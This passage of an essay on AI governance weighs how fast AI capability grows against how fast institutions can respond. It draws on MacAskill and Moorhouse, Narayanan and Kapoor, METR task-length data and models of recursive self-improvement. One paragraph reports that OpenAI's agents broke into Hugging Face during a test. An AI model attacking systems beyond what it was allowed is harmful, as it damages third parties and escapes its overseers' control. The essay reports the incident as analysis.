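A serious drawback of deciding early is that people know less. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of the following century's problems, so they favor rules that take effect only under certain conditions. For example, countries could agree now to restrict claims to resources in space once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what will count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without a definition, each advance may look too small to justify action. The agreement would also have to say who measures AI's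 share of the work, since AI companies have the best information and the most to lose from a rule that slows them down.

### When feedback arrives too late

Popper's piecemeal reform, MacAskill's protopianism and OpenAI's iterative deployment all require people to learn from one step before they take the next. If capability doubles every d months and people take T months to respond to a problem, capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before their response takes effect.

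| Time to respond | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 4 years | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

Capability here means the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Suppose a legislature starts work on a law when AI can do one-hour tasks and finishes two years later. At the faster rate, AI can by then do 64-hour tasks. The legislators have based the law on experience with a very different system, although the new one isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

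Faster progress also leaves less time to correct the law. Ten doublings take almost six years at the slower rate, long enough to pass two such laws in succession, but at the faster rate they take 40 months, enough for only one.

Faster progress also increases the disadvantage of stopping alone. A developer that pauses for six months while an equally advanced rival continues falls behind by a factor of 1.8 at the slower rate and 2.8 at the faster one. If all developers stop together, none loses its relative position at either rate. Rapid progress therefore makes an agreement to stop together more valuable, although it leaves less time to negotiate one.

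Plans also go out of date faster. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse used a doubling time of seven months for the length of tasks AI can do, and expected AI to be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years. If AI could do one-hour tasks at the start, month-long tasks were a little over seven doublings away. That would take about four years and four months at their rate, but two and a half years if the doubling time is four months.

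### How speed can help

Rapid progress can reduce state risk, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Suppose the world must develop a century's worth of technology before it is safe, and faces a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year until then. The total risk is about 39% if this takes a hundred years and 5% if it takes ten.

This assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to rise significantly for many years, as new technologies such as engineered diseases and swarms of tiny armed drones arrive in quick succession. If the yearly risk rises tenfold, to 5%, the total over ten years is about 40%, so speed brings no benefit.

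AI could also help institutions respond faster. It might forecast the effects of a policy or find agreements that human diplomats would miss. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine rival countries' AI negotiators sharing secret information, then reporting only the final deal and forgetting everything else. Countries could then negotiate without revealing their secrets to rivals, which is a common obstacle to treaties, provided each trusted the other's AI to forget what it had learned.

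Some parts of government would still take as long as before. Suppose a law takes two years to pass, with half that time spent on analysis and drafting and half on hearings, votes and consultation. If AI does the first half ten times faster, the law takes just over 13 months. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would grow about tenfold in that time instead of 64-fold, a big improvement that would still leave legislators more than three doublings behind.

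They would also have to be willing and able to use the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British officials working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. They recommend changing the rules and training staff in advance, because the delay in adopting AI advice could be longer than the time the advice saves.

Lowering the peak speed of progress would also help institutions keep up. A country with a large lead could slow down at the most dangerous point, or governments could require safety tests before every release. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the intelligence explosion sooner. If researchers find more of the improvements to algorithms now, AI will have fewer left to find all at once later. This resembles OpenAI's argument about unused computing power and has a similar weakness. If early improvements also help researchers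 make later ones, the peak could arrive sooner without being any lower, leaving people less time to prepare.

### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through society. They think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from use, so even very fast research wouldn't change the world until people had built products and reorganised their work around them. They expect this to take decades, and they think people who expect sudden disruption are wrong to focus on the speed of research.

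Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factories benefited only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, companies also have to test their products slowly. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trials, because engineers couldn't safely put far more cars on the road after every improvement. Testing can also miss problems. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis.

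Many people may try a technology long before it changes much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, ordinary gradual policy can work. Each industry's regulator can respond to problems as they appear, as financial regulators did after the "Flash Crash" of 2010 by adding circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. This example also suggests how slow institutions can govern fast systems. People may take months to agree on a circuit breaker, but once in place it acts without waiting for them, though it protects only against dangers that somebody has foreseen well enough to measure.

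Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, as protection against dangers nobody foresees. They would fund research on how people misuse AI, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because any restriction would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper, and because everybody would depend on the same few systems. In a later guide on their AI as Normal Technology website, they stress that calling AI normal doesn't make its effects predictable, and that policymakers will have to react nimbly.

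### Where slow adoption doesn't protect people

The AI Futures Project disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. It also argues that people should prepare for dangers that aren't yet immediate.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves make an important exception for misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator before using AI to cause harm. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. For years, programs have been better than people at some kinds of search for software flaws, and defenders benefited because they could use the same programs on their own systems. The change was still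 painful, since for a while even 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

They estimate that restrictions on the best models could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because freely available models follow so closely. Schools, hospitals and power grids would then need better defences whether or not governments restricted the best models. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little of this work, and that the American government is bad at coordinating many agencies and passing the necessary laws. Resilience reduces the need to predict exactly what will go wrong, but somebody still has to build the defences before an attack. Governments that are too slow to restrict AI sensibly may also be too slow to do this.

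The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for the claim that risks arise mainly from use. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted the model most responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a laboratory test is also use, and that ordinary engineering, such as better sandboxes and monitoring, was the right response. Even so, businesses' slow adoption of technology, which takes decades, protected nobody in this case.

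### What the evidence of 2026 shows

The best-known evidence of rapid progress is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. That is a 1,400-fold increase in four years, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months.

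METR, which makes these measurements, calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the doubling time had been 89 days since 2024. The average since 2019 was closer to seven months. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. These differences matter a great deal for a law that lasts two years, because an 89-day doubling time would produce almost 300-fold growth in that period.

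The measure has serious limits. The headline figures are for tasks that a model completes only half the time, and many jobs require far greater reliability. METR also considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Import AI reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought AI might reach about 100 hours by the end of 2026, but METR couldn't confirm this with its current tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tasks easiest to score are usually the least like real professional work. The figures are therefore good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but weaker evidence of how soon it could replace a researcher.

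The companies' own figures suggest AI already does much of their programming. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and nobody outside the company has checked them. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two research projects but gave up on the best ideas too early.

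Even if AI makes researchers more productive, progress may not keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find still better algorithms. But the remaining improvements may also become harder to find. In their basic model, progress accelerates without extra people or computing power if

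a + b × c > 1

A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency changes the pace of further improvement by a%, before counting any extra help from AI, and raises AI's capability by c%. Each 1% gain in capability speeds up improvement by b%, so the total change in pace is (a + bc)%. If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.8% and growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful and b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1% and growth keeps accelerating. The acceleration could still end later if researchers ran short of data, computing power for experiments or some human skill that AI lacked.

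Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would cross this threshold if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI's abilities, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive at the current rate and four times as productive at the threshold rate. They also find that the gain per point has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their estimate is a very loose first draft and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

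Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors, and find that this produces explosive growth within six years. This result is more dramatic than Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, but the two are compatible, and Basil Halperin worked on both. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while the simulation assumes that AI has already taken over software research completely.

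*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that the feedback from each AI model helping to build the next can become strong enough to sustain itself before progress visibly speeds up. Governments that wait to see an acceleration may therefore respond only after that point. Rapid progress can also occur without such feedback, for example because companies are buying more chips. A good warning system would therefore measure how much each model helps to build the next, information that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of figures they think companies could safely release, including the split of research spending between staff, data and computing power.

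Evidence from ordinary businesses is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms seem to be adopting AI much faster than they are learning to profit from it.

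### Research, adoption and response

AI can advance rapidly inside laboratories while most of the economy changes slowly, because AI companies face few of the usual barriers to adoption. They understand their own models and can test new code immediately. How much time people have to respond depends on the problem.

| Question | Speed that sets the deadline | Who has to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer learn from one model before training the next? | Research inside the company | Its safety staff and managers |
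| Can workers and public services adapt? | Adoption across the economy | Employers and governments |
| Can society withstand misuse? | The spread of dangerous abilities | Software makers, hospitals and other possible targets |
| Can inspectors find secret projects? | The falling cost of training | The governments that signed the treaty |

Slow adoption is a good reason to introduce employment policies gradually and correct them as evidence arrives. It does little to justify letting an AI company delay security improvements until a law passes two years later. Slow adoption is almost irrelevant to a treaty, because a military can develop AI in secret without selling it to anyone.

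Slow adoption also supports Irving's view that people would lose less from a halt to research than they fear. Narayanan and Kapoor still have reasons to oppose one, including the difficulty of enforcing it and the power it would give governments.
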